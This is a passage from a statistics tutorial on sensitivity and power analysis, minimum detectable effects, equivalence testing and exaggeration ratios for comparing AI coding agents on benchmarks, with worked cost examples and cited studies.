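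"Sensitivity analysis" without the word "power" usually means testing whether a conclusion holds when the assumptions or the analysis change, such as by removing tasks with faulty scorers, using a different grader or counting crashed runs as failures. A study can report this kind of analysis without a sensitivity power analysis, so readers can't tell from "we conducted a sensitivity analysis" what effect the study could detect.

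The terms for the two thresholds also vary. Lakens calls the critical effect the "minimal statistically detectable effect", which is easy to confuse with the MDE. *Statistical Sensitiveness for Science* (Perezgonzalez, 2016) proposes a "sensitiveness analysis" that bases the sample size on the critical effect. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the research, then finds the smallest sample in which an observed effect of that size would be significant.

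With a gap of 15 points and two runs per agent on each task, this approach needs 43 tasks, about half of the 88 required for 80% power. However, a study with 43 tasks would miss a true gap of 15 points half the time. Perezgonzalez defends the approach for researchers who follow the statistician Ronald Fisher in testing only a null hypothesis, with no alternative hypothesis for which to calculate power. An evaluator who wants to avoid missing a real difference needs the larger sample.

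### When the numbers are very small

The multiple of 2.80 is valid only if the estimate is approximately normal and its standard error is reliable. If a study has only a few tasks or groups of related runs, the evaluator can find the MDE by simulation instead. They choose a true gap, generate thousands of artificial data sets with that gap, apply the planned test to each and count how often the result is significant. They repeat this with larger gaps until 80% of the results are significant.

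*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), in which teams of agents trade in markets, uses this method because its data have only 12 clusters. The standard formulas assume independent errors and would have overstated the study's power. For one set of effects, simulated power stayed below 80% even for effects of ten standard errors, so the paper reports no MDE for them, although a standard formula would have produced one.

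For a simple pass-or-fail comparison, the evaluator can calculate the power exactly. Suppose a new agent and an older control agent each get ten runs on different tasks, which costs $6,000, and the control never succeeds. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between the groups at least this unevenly. If the new agent succeeds four times, the probability that all four successes would fall in its group by chance is 210/4,845, or 4.3%. A two-sided test doubles this to 8.7%, which is not significant. With five successes, the two-sided p-value is 3.3%, so the new agent needs at least five successes for a significant result.

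The power is then the probability of five or more successes in ten runs. It reaches 80% when the new agent's true success rate is about 58%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would reach significance in only 37% of such studies, even though the control can't do the tasks. If the control succeeds once, the new agent needs seven successes instead of five.

Fisher's test is conservative, in that its false alarm rate is usually well below 5%. A common approximate test, based on the normal distribution, gives a significant p-value of 2.5% for four successes against none, but it isn't reliable for such small samples. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which gives a p-value of 4.3% for the same result. With the mid-p test, the true success rate needed for 80% power falls from 58% to about 48%.

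Paired comparisons have a similar limit. If each agent attempts every task once, the exact version of McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails, because the rest don't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. When there are five such tasks and all favour the same agent, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six, it is 3.1%. The exact test therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six such tasks.

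This limit matters most when agents are close to solving the whole benchmark. If one agent solves all 40 tasks and another solves 35, the gap is 12.5 points and all five tasks on which they differ favour the first agent, but the result still isn't significant. Adding tasks that both agents solve would not make it significant.

If each agent runs once on each of 20 tasks, the variances assumed in the running example imply that two agents that are equally good overall would have different outcomes on about eight tasks. If they differ on exactly eight, the result is significant only if all eight favour the same agent, which is an observed gap of 40 points, because a split of seven to one has a p-value of 7.0%.

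Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss the same split in a study of 21 children whose airways were tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gave a p-value of 7.0%, while the mid-p version gave 3.9%.

Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. In those with 30 pairs or fewer, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged only 0.9%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, although its construction doesn't guarantee this. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against reporting the exact one. With the mid-p test, five differing tasks can be enough for significance.

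Evaluation software may make this choice without the user noticing. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that offers McNemar's test and uses the exact version whenever fewer than 25 tasks differ. The library also has a permutation test, which can handle averages over repeated runs. This test randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference and checks how often the overall gap is as large as the observed one. It has the same minimum of six tasks, because five non-zero differences allow only 32 combinations of signs, and two of those are as extreme as a result in which all five point the same way.

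An evaluator should calculate power for the test they plan to use. Chandrahas's power function uses a normal approximation for two proportions by default, with simulation as an alternative. For 20 tasks, the approximation could overstate the power of the exact test.

### The smallest gap that matters

An evaluator can judge whether an MDE of 31 points is small enough only after setting the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would change a decision or a scientific conclusion. If that effect is a gap of 40 points, the study would detect it about 95% of the time. But the study would miss a gap of 10 points in about six cases out of seven, so it is not sensitive enough if a gap that small matters.

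For a practical decision, they can often derive it from costs. The company from the earlier example has 2,000 jobs worth $500 each, so raising the success rate by one percentage point means 20 more completed jobs, or $10,000. Suppose switching to a new agent costs $60,000 in engineering work, and the new agent costs $20 more per job, or $40,000 across all 2,000 jobs. The company breaks even if the new agent's success rate is 10 points higher, so smaller gaps aren't worth acting on.

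In the running example, an observed gap twice that size would not be significant. Spreading the engineering cost over 20,000 jobs instead of 2,000 lowers the break-even gap to 4.6 points. The same study can therefore be sensitive enough for one user but far too weak for another.

The smallest effect of interest is harder to choose for research claims, because no single user bears the costs and benefits. Lakens advises researchers to discuss with their peers which effects would be meaningful, and he accepts that people will disagree. For coding agents, a natural reference point is the size of improvement that others already act on. Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported improvement of 3% might justify adopting a new model or investing in a line of research. If the smallest effect of interest is 3 percentage points, the running example would need about 2,180 tasks for 80% power. This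 would require 8,720 runs and cost about $2.6 million.

Someone repeating an earlier study can use its sensitivity as a guide if the original researchers never specified which effects matter. Lakens describes Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach, which uses as its benchmark the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. In the running example, that effect is about 17 points. A replication with 2.5 times as many observations, here 50 tasks, has about 80% power to reject an effect that large if there is actually no difference. The 33% is a convention, so this method is a fallback for when nobody can say what size of gap would matter.

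The expected effect can differ from the smallest effect worth acting on. A developer may expect a new scaffold to raise the success rate by 20 points but still want to adopt it if the gain is only 5. A study designed to detect a 20-point gain could easily miss the smaller one. On large, cheap benchmarks, a test may instead detect a half-point improvement that isn't worth the work of deploying. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises evaluators to separate statistical from engineering importance when they design the test.

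*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares its minimum detectable effect (MDE) with its margin for practical equivalence. The study plans to examine 288 pairs of situations from 144 tasks, with three repetitions in each condition. It treats conditions that differ by up to 5 points as practically equivalent, but its standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points implies an MDE of 8 to 10 points. The paper concludes that the design can establish the direction of its main effects but can't support claims about the 5-point margin, which would require about 1,500 effective pairs. An earlier draft gave the MDE as 4 to 5 points, which would have made the design look adequate, but the paper corrects that figure because it did not follow from its own formula.

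*Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* warns that a study can end inconclusively even if its MDE equals the smallest effect of interest. Suppose the company pays for enough runs to bring the MDE to 10 points, its break-even gap. The standard error is then about 3.6 points, and an observed gap of 10 points has an interval from 3 to 17. The company can then conclude that the new agent is better, but not that it is better by enough to cover the cost of switching. To show that, it would need a minimum-effect test, which compares the estimate with 10 points instead of zero. With the same standard error and a two-sided 5% level, this test has 80% power only if the true gap is about 20 points.

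## How the minimum detectable effect depends on its assumptions

The 31-point MDE in the running example depends on values that the evaluator assumed before any runs, including the two variances, a correlation of 0.5 between the agents, 20 unrelated tasks and a single test. The MDE is a fixed multiple of the standard error, so a standard error 20% larger than assumed makes the MDE 20% larger too. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the multiples from the normal distribution.

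| Change to the running example | MDE |
|---|---|
| None | 31 points |
| Correlation between the agents of 0 | 36 points |
| Correlation between the agents of 0.9 | 27 points |
| Success rates near 20% instead of 50% | 25 points |
| Five tasks from each of four projects, gaps correlated at 0.1 within a project | 37 points |
| The same, correlated at 0.3 | 46 points |
| Three comparisons instead of one | 36 points |
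| Ten comparisons | 41 points |

### Variance

Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data with many runs per task. With only two runs per task, the gap between the agents' average scores varies across tasks partly by luck. In the running example, the observed gaps have a variance of 1/4 across tasks, but the between-task variance is only 1/12. An evaluator who enters 1/4 as the between-task variance and then adds the within-task variance counts the luck twice and gets an MDE of 40 points instead of 31. If the new study uses the same number of runs per task, a simpler way to get the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the observed gaps by the square root of the number of tasks.

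If there are no earlier data, the evaluator can run a pilot, but a small pilot measures a standard deviation badly. For normally distributed scores, the sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which gives these intervals for independent runs:

| Pilot runs | Cost at $300 a run | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $900 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate |
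| 10 | $3,000 | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
| 20 | $6,000 | 0.76 to 1.46 times |
| 70 | $21,000 | 0.86 to 1.20 times |

An MDE estimated at 31 points from a ten-run pilot could therefore really be anywhere from about 21 to 57 points. The estimate is too low in 56% of ten-run pilots and 63% of three-run pilots, and an estimate that is too low makes a study look more sensitive than it is.

Medical trials have the same problem. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of published trials that found planners had underestimated the variation for 80% of outcomes. A quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many patients, so their MDE was more than twice what the planners had calculated. A later review found underestimates only about half the time, but the errors were still large.

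One remedy, which Browne proposed in 1995, is to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes versions with 80% and 95% limits. For a ten-run pilot, these multiply the standard deviation by 1.29 and 1.65, so a minimum detectable effect of 31 points becomes 40 or 51. Teare and colleagues consider a larger pilot much more efficient than inflating the estimate this way, and recommend at least 70 participants. Seventy pilot runs at $300 each would leave $3,000 of the $24,000 budget for the study.

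The variance of pass-or-fail scores is easier to estimate because it depends only on the success rate. If five of ten pilot runs succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, but the standard deviation of a single outcome varies only from 0.43 to 0.50 over that range. The variance of one outcome is at most 1/4, the value used in the running example. Unless the agents tend to succeed on opposite tasks, the formula therefore gives an MDE of at most 44 points for this design, and an evaluator can report that upper limit without running a pilot.

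The variance estimate fails if every pilot run has the same result. Ten failures, for example, give a sample variance of zero, and entering that in the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of zero.

### Baseline success rate

The baseline success rate usually comes from the older agent's published score, which may have been measured with a different scaffold or token limit. An error in this rate changes the MDE most when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Under the simpler plan, with 40 different tasks per agent, the MDE for an improvement is about 25 points if the older agent is assumed to succeed 10% of the time. If its true rate is 40%, the MDE is about 30 points.

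With a 10% baseline, an evaluator who applies the older agent's variance to both agents would calculate a minimum detectable effect of 19 points. This is too low, because results vary more for an agent that succeeds 35% of the time than for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

A low baseline can also make a study look more sensitive than it is. A gain of 25 points from a 10% baseline means the new agent succeeds three and a half times as often. The same study has less than 80% power to detect any decline, because even an agent that always failed would be only 10 points worse.

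Teare and colleagues recommend 60 to 100 participants per group to estimate an event rate. Most agent evaluators can't afford this, but they can assume a cautious value instead. For example, the trial protocol *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* uses one-sided 90% confidence limits from its pilot, in the conservative direction, for both standard deviations and baseline rates. For a success rate, the conservative direction is towards 50%.

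### Correlation between the agents

In the running example, the MDE is about 36 points when the correlation between the agents' chances of success is 0, 31 points when it is 0.5, and 27 points when it is 0.9, so assuming too high a correlation understates the MDE. If the agents have opposite strengths, with a correlation of −0.5, the MDE is 40 points.

Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, but a small study can't measure them precisely. A correlation of 0.5 observed across 20 tasks has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Random variation between runs also lowers the measured correlation. If the agents' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, their average scores over two runs have a correlation of only 0.25. An evaluator who enters 0.25 in the formula gets a minimum detectable effect of 34 points instead of 31, which errs on the cautious side.

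A correlation of 0.5 is probably too low for two versions of one agent, in which case the study can detect smaller effects than the evaluator reports. For two agents built on different models, assuming 0.9 is justified only if there are records of both on similar tasks.

### Independence of the tasks

Tasks from the same software project can favour the same agent, for example because it handles that project's test system better. With five tasks from each of four projects and a correlation of 0.3 between the gaps within a project, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The MDE rises by a factor of √2.2, from 31 to 46 points.

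The evaluator can estimate this effect from the data with clustered standard errors, which add up the results within each project and measure how much the totals vary. With few projects, though, the estimate is imprecise and tends to be too low. Pesaran and Xie (2026) show in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that the relative bias of the usual variance estimates is of order 1/G, where G is the number of clusters. In the simplest case, an average over equally large clusters, Miller's formula gives about (G − 1)/G of the true variance. With four projects, the standard error is about 13% too low.

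Even after correcting the bias, an estimate from four totals is very imprecise, so the usual practice is to use a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With four projects, this raises the critical effect from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors and the MDE in the example with a correlation of 0.3 from 46 to roughly 70 points.

Pesaran and Xie compared several improved methods, including the jackknife, which recalculates the result leaving out one cluster at a time, and the wild bootstrap, which randomly reweights the clusters' errors. No method was best in every simulation. In designs with only two treated clusters, the results were less reliable, and none of the tests had any power when the effect varied widely between clusters. Their own correction can produce a negative variance estimate when very few clusters receive the treatment.

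Ignoring the projects doesn't solve the problem, because clustering at too fine a level generally leads to many false alarms, as the guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports. Clustering too coarsely reduces power and can also cause some false alarms, according to the guide. When the right level is unclear, a cautious rule is to use the level that gives the larger standard error. The guide also suggests reporting the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, which would show whether one project accounts for most of the gap.

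### The number of tests

The MDE of 31 points assumes one comparison with a 5% false alarm rate. If the evaluator makes ten independent comparisons at that level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons.

Three agents allow three pairwise comparisons. If each pair has the same standard error as in the running example, the correction raises the MDE to 36 points. Five agents allow ten comparisons, which raises it to 41 points. The evaluator should count the comparisons from a list written before the first run. That list should include every outcome they would report as a finding, such as partial credit, cost or success on a subset of tasks. Leaving any out makes the stated MDE too small.

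### When the normal approximation fails

An MDE is meaningful only if the planned test's actual false alarm rate matches its stated rate. The usual intervals and tests rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well these intervals and tests work with few tasks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). They ran this experiment of 80,000 simulated evaluations, repeated it five times, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

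Normal-theory intervals missed the true rate too often. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also missed it too often, because resampling can't supply outcomes missing from a small sample.

If an agent solves every task or none, the estimated variance is zero and the normal-theory interval shrinks to a single point. With success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens in half of all evaluations with three tasks and in 18% of those with ten. Direct calculation under the same assumption gives coverage of about 50% with three tasks and 77% with ten. With ten tasks, nearly all of the shortfall from nominal coverage comes from evaluations in which every run had the same result.

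Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single success rate. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the result, based on the variance that each rate would imply, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when every task succeeds. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, here one that treats all success rates as equally likely, and updates it with the results. It gives almost the same range. Both had close to the intended coverage at every sample size tested.

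The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same distribution that the method uses as a prior. A correctly calculated Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal-theory interval's. The Wilson interval performed well without a prior.

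For paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method tested had poor coverage in small samples. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. When comparing two models on separate questions, intervals based on the t distribution had better coverage than those based on the normal distribution, but in very small samples they were more than 100 points wide.

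Miller defends using the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated. He also suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal-theory methods work with thousands of questions, but they don't name a minimum sample size because it depends on the context. The normal approximation requires fewer tasks when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. With 20 tasks, an evaluator should check the approximation before relying on it.

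### Simulating the planned analysis

Researchers can carry out this check for almost any design by simulation, which the previous section described for data with few clusters. The simulated analysis should include every step that affects the result, such as corrections for multiple tests and rules for excluding crashed runs.

The simulated agents must tend to fail on the same tasks. Bowyer and colleagues achieve this by drawing a pair of correlated normal values for each task, one for each agent, and counting a value above zero as a success. For success rates of 60% and 90%, the normal distributions have means of 0.25 and 1.28. This produces one run per agent on each task. To simulate repeated runs, the evaluator can instead draw a correlated pair of success probabilities for each task and then use them to generate each run separately.

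The first simulation should have no gap between the agents. If the share of significant results exceeds 5% by more than chance in the simulation can explain, the test gives too many false alarms and its apparent power is misleading. With 2,000 simulated data sets for each gap tested, the estimated power has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

The planned test's MDE can differ noticeably from the formula's. Suppose each agent attempts the 20 tasks once and the evaluator plans an exact McNemar test. The formula gives an MDE of about 40 percentage points. If the success rates are equally far above and below 50% and the agents' outcomes have a correlation of 1/6, as in the running example, the exact test has only about 68% power to detect a 40-point gap. It reaches 80% power at a gap of about 45 points.

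A simulation uses the same guesses about variance and correlation as the formula, so the evaluator should repeat it with other plausible values and report a range. In the running example, a correlation of 0.9 would lower the MDE to 27 points. A correlation of 0, with slight dependence within projects (0.1) and three comparisons instead of one, would raise it to 49 points. The evaluator could report an MDE of 31 points with a plausible range of 27 to 49, and state which assumptions produce each end.

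Researchers can later check their planning values against the data. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) planned 30 runs per configuration, assuming that scores in moderately noisy configurations had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. In the collected data, the standard deviation was at least that large for ten pairs of model and benchmark and nine pairs of reasoning strategy and benchmark.

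### Errors that no MDE includes

All these calculations cover only chance variation between runs and tasks. A systematic error shifts the estimate in the same direction every time, so the standard error doesn't include it and more runs don't remove it.

Faulty scoring can create a false gap between agents, and a larger sample makes that gap more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose two agents both solve 60% of tasks, but the scorer rejects a tenth of one agent's correct solutions because of how that agent formats its files. Its measured rate is then 54%, which creates a false gap of 6 points. With 20 tasks, this gap would be statistically significant only about 8% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the minimum detectable effect would be about 3 points, and the test would almost always detect the false gap.

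Potatmitis and colleagues found something similar when they clarified their prompts and repaired the parsers that extract answers from a model's text. Average scores rose for every reasoning strategy, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. Readers could not have seen from the original intervals that the scores were too low.

The prompt changes also illustrate weak elicitation, where the evaluator fails to get an agent to show what it can do. Poor instructions, missing tools or a low token limit can cause it. If the evaluator spends weeks adjusting one agent's scaffold and an afternoon on the other's, the measured gap between the agents partly reflects the difference in preparation.

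The tasks may also be unrepresentative. If the evaluator includes only tasks that a program can score, the study can have a small MDE and still give little information about work that requires expert judgement.

Finally, a provider may change a model during the study without changing its name. If the evaluator tests one agent in June and the other in July, the measured difference between them includes the effect of any update made in between. Alternating the agents' runs spreads the update over both, though it still affects them unequally if they use different models. The evaluator should record the exact model version and date of each run so that readers can see which runs came before a known update.

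## What can be concluded from a comparison with few runs

Suppose the evaluator completes the 80 runs and agent A leads agent B by 20 points. That is less than the critical effect of 22 points, so the gap isn't significant (p = 0.07). Many reports would argue that the study had 80% power to detect a gap of 31 points and found no significant gap, so the true gap must be smaller than 31 points.

The confidence interval contradicts this. It runs from −2 to 42 points, so the data are compatible with no gap as well as with a gap of 35 or 40 points. Even a gap of 41 points, which the study had about 96% power to detect, is inside the interval.

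The argument would be valid if a true gap of 31 points always gave a significant result, but it does so only 80% of the time. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist behind the 80% convention, defended a weaker version, which Hoenig and Heisey (2001) criticise in *The Abuse of Power*. An evaluator who concludes "smaller than 31 points" after every non-significant result will be wrong in at most 20% of the studies where the true gap is 31 points or more. This bound holds in the long run if the actual power matches the planned power, but 20% is four times the error rate that evaluators usually accept when they claim a difference. The rule also ignores the size of the observed gap, as Hoenig and Heisey point out.

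None of the results in this table is significant, so the rule treats them all alike:

| Observed gap | 95% interval | Chance of a gap this small or smaller if the true gap is 31 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −22 to 22 | 0.3% |
| 10 points | −12 to 32 | 3% |
| 20 points | −2 to 42 | 16% |
| Just under 22 points | 0 to 44 | 20% |

If the observed gap is 9 points or less, the 95% interval excludes a 31-point gap. If the observed gap is between 9 and 22 points, the interval includes a 31-point gap, and the argument from power gives the wrong answer.

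Before the first run, the evaluator can use the sensitivity analysis to claim that if the true gap is 31 points and the planning assumptions hold, about 80% of studies like this one will find a significant difference. This claim is about the design and is equally true whether the observed gap is 0 or 20 points, so it can't be used to determine which true gaps a particular result rules out. That requires the confidence interval, which is calculated from the observed gap and the variation in the data. If the runs varied more than planned and the standard error was 14 points instead of 11, the interval around a 20-point gap would run from −7 to 47, while the MDE in the proposal would still be 31.

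### Two misuses of power after the data

Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting non-significant results. Some recommended observed power, which is determined entirely by the p-value. In a test based on the normal distribution at the 5% level, a two-sided p-value of 5% always gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 20% gives 25%, and a p-value of 50% gives 10%. The 20-point gap has a p-value of 7%, so its observed power is 43%.

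In an ordinary test of this kind, a non-significant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less, though Hoenig and Heisey note that tests with skewed statistics can be exceptions. Observed power therefore can't support the argument people hope to make with it, that a test had high power and still found nothing, so the effect is probably absent rather than missed. Editors and reviewers still ask for the number. Lakens advises authors to refuse and to report a sensitivity power analysis instead, covering the smallest effect of interest and a realistic range of expected effects.

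Other articles recommended calculating the detectable effect from the variation in the finished study and treating it as an upper limit on the true effect. Suppose two studies run each agent twice per task, one with 20 tasks and the other with 40, and both observe a gap of 15 points.

| | 20 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum detectable effect | 31 points | 22 points |
| p-value | 18% | 6% |
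| 95% interval | −7 to 37 | −0.5 to 30.5 |

Someone who judges by power would say that the 40-task study gives stronger evidence that the agents are equal, because it could have detected a smaller gap and still found nothing significant. But its p-value is lower and its interval only just includes zero, so it gives stronger evidence that they differ. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. (In their own example, the two studies have the same sample size and differ only in how much the data vary.)

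In a review of *"The Abuse of Power"* by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey, the blogger vgherard (2024) finds the minimum detectable effect (MDE) a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a non-significant result. The example partly supports this. The 40-task study has the smaller MDE, and its interval excludes gaps above about 31 points, whereas the other study's interval extends to 37. A small MDE indicates that the interval is narrow, but not where it lies. vgherard still considers the confidence interval much better suited to conveying the uncertainty, because it has a clear probabilistic meaning, namely that a known share of such intervals contains the true value.

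### Showing that a gap is small

To claim that two agents perform about equally well, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption to an ordinary test. The evaluator chooses a margin, assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and must then use the data to reject that assumption. Hoenig and Heisey explain that, in the usual procedure, the evaluator can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.

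In the running example, the 90% interval extends 18 points to either side of the estimate. The observed gap is 20 points, so the interval runs from about 2 to 38, and the evaluator can't claim that the true gap is smaller than 31 points. An observed gap within 13 points of zero would have supported that claim.

The power approach and the equivalence test respond to more data in opposite ways. The table shows the largest observed gap at which each would conclude that the true gap is smaller than 31 points:

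| Tasks, two runs per agent on each | Power approach | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 18 points |
| 80 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 320 | 5 points | 26 points |

With 320 tasks and an observed gap of 10 points, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points, which rules out a gap of 31 points. The power approach can't be used to reach that conclusion, because it applies only when the observed gap is not statistically significant, and this one is. Under the power approach, better data therefore make it harder to show that a gap is small, when they should make it easier.

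A study designed to detect a gap of a certain size usually needs only slightly more data to rule out a gap that large. In Lakens's example, a study with 90% power needs 133 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and 136 to rule one out if there is no true difference. In the running example, with 20 tasks and a margin of 31 points, the evaluator would show equivalence about 75% of the time if the agents were truly equal.

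Few people would call two agents equivalent when one's success rate might be 30 percentage points higher. For the company that breaks even at a 10-point gap, the natural margin is 10 points. This study could not show equivalence within that margin, because even if the observed gap were zero, the 90% interval would run from −18 to 18 points. Showing equivalence within 10 points with 80% power would take 215 tasks, or 860 runs, and cost $258,000.

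The evaluator has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. An observed gap of zero would support equivalence within 19 points, so someone who sees that result and then picks 19 as the margin can pass the test, even though nobody would have defended that margin beforehand.

### What the power curve is still good for

Hoenig and Heisey write that once a researcher has a confidence interval, power calculations "yield no additional insights." They are right about deciding which true effects the data support. But power calculations can still help readers judge whether the study was worth running and how much attention to pay to a summary that reports only "no significant difference."

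The power curve gives the answer to the second of these. A study like the running example gives a non-significant result 95% of the time if the two agents are equally good, and 85% of the time if the true gap is 10 points. A non-significant result alone is therefore almost no evidence about whether a 10-point gap exists. If the true gap is 31 points, the figure falls to 20%, so the same result is moderately strong evidence against a gap that large. A reader could conclude more from the observed gap and its standard error, but headlines and abstracts often leave these out.

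An evaluator who didn't report a power curve can add one later, as long as its effect sizes don't come from the observed result. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that criticisms of observed power don't apply to every power analysis run after data collection.

### Planning by the width of the interval

If the conclusion will be based on the interval anyway, the evaluator could plan the study around the interval from the start. Higgs and Amrhein (2025) argue for this in *Giving less power to statistical power*, an article mainly for researchers who experiment on animals. They recommend drawing a "quantitative backdrop," a number line showing which effects would matter in practice, which would not, and which fall in a grey area between.

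In their example, a drug has to reduce blood pressure by at least 10 units to be clinically relevant, and a reduction of less than 6 units is too small to matter. The researchers aim for an interval less than 4 units wide, so that it can't include both relevant and irrelevant effects. They count a study as successful if its interval falls clearly in one region, regardless of the p-value.

Higgs and Amrhein also apply the method when cost, ethics or logistics cap the sample size. Researchers work out how wide the interval will be at that size, slide it along the number line and write down how they would interpret it at each position. They may find, before spending anything, that the study isn't worth doing.

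For the company in the running example, suppose that a lead of more than 10 points for the new agent justifies switching, a lead of less than 5 doesn't, and a lead in between might, because the costs are uncertain. The interval will be 44 points wide, so if the observed lead is between −12 and 27 points, it will include both leads that justify switching and leads that don't. That will happen about 85% of the time if the agents are equal, and 73% of the time if the new agent is truly 20 points better. An interval narrower than 5 points, which couldn't include both, would take about 1,540 tasks and cost $1.8 million.

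Lakens relays an objection from Richard Morey that most planning for precision is really a hypothesis test. By this argument, researchers who want an interval narrow enough to tell one effect from another should plan for enough power to reject the second effect. The company's exercise does resemble two tests, one against 5 points and one against 10. Higgs and Amrhein concede that researchers can use precision this way. They advise against merely checking whether an interval contains zero, and against treating values just outside the interval as impossible.

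The two approaches use the same standard error, so neither makes 80 runs more informative. The backdrop has the advantage of making the evaluator say in advance what a lead of 3, 8 or 20 points would mean for the decision, a step they can skip in a power analysis with a default effect size. The backdrop's disadvantage is that the evaluator can't tell from the width alone how often the study will reach a clear answer. That still requires assuming true gaps and calculating probabilities, as with the 85% and 73% above.

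### When a small study finds a difference

A significant result from a small study can also mislead. In the running example, an observed gap has to exceed 22 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant estimate is more than twice the true gap or has the wrong sign.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose measuring both problems in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The other measure is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which they call the Type S error rate. If λ is the true gap divided by its standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

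wrong-sign rate = Φ(−1.96 − λ) / [Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−1.96 − λ)]

The denominator is the power, and the numerator is the part of it that comes from significant results in the wrong direction. For a true gap of 10 points, λ is 0.89. The power is about 15%, of which 0.2 points come from results in the wrong direction, so the wrong-sign rate is about 1.5%. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
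|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 26 points | 13 | 30% |
| 5 points | 7% | 27 points | 5.3 | 11% |
| 10 points | 15% | 28 points | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 20 points | 43% | 30 points | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| 31 points | 80% | 35 points | 1.1 | almost never |

The average significant estimate depends mostly on the significance threshold, so it hardly changes as the true gap rises from 2 to 20 points. A significant gap of 28 points is therefore of little help in distinguishing a trivial advantage from a substantial one. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign when it is below about 10%.

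The value assumed for the true gap in this calculation has to come from outside the study. An evaluator who observes a gap of 28 points and treats it as the true gap will calculate a power of 71%, and the study will look reasonably sensitive. If the true gap was 10 points, the power was only 15%. Only a large estimate can be significant in a small study, so any significant result will make the design look adequate when power is calculated this way.

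Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant (standard error 3.3 points), but earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average. Even nearly 3,000 people were too few to reliably estimate an effect as small as the plausible one.

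They also warn against using the smallest effect of interest in this calculation, because an effect can be important without being plausible. The smallest effect of interest shows whether a study can settle a decision, while a plausible effect shows how far to trust a significant result. For two versions of one agent, past improvements on similar benchmarks are a natural basis for choosing a plausible effect. If those improvements were typically 3 to 5 points, a significant 28-point gap in the running example would probably be a large overestimate.

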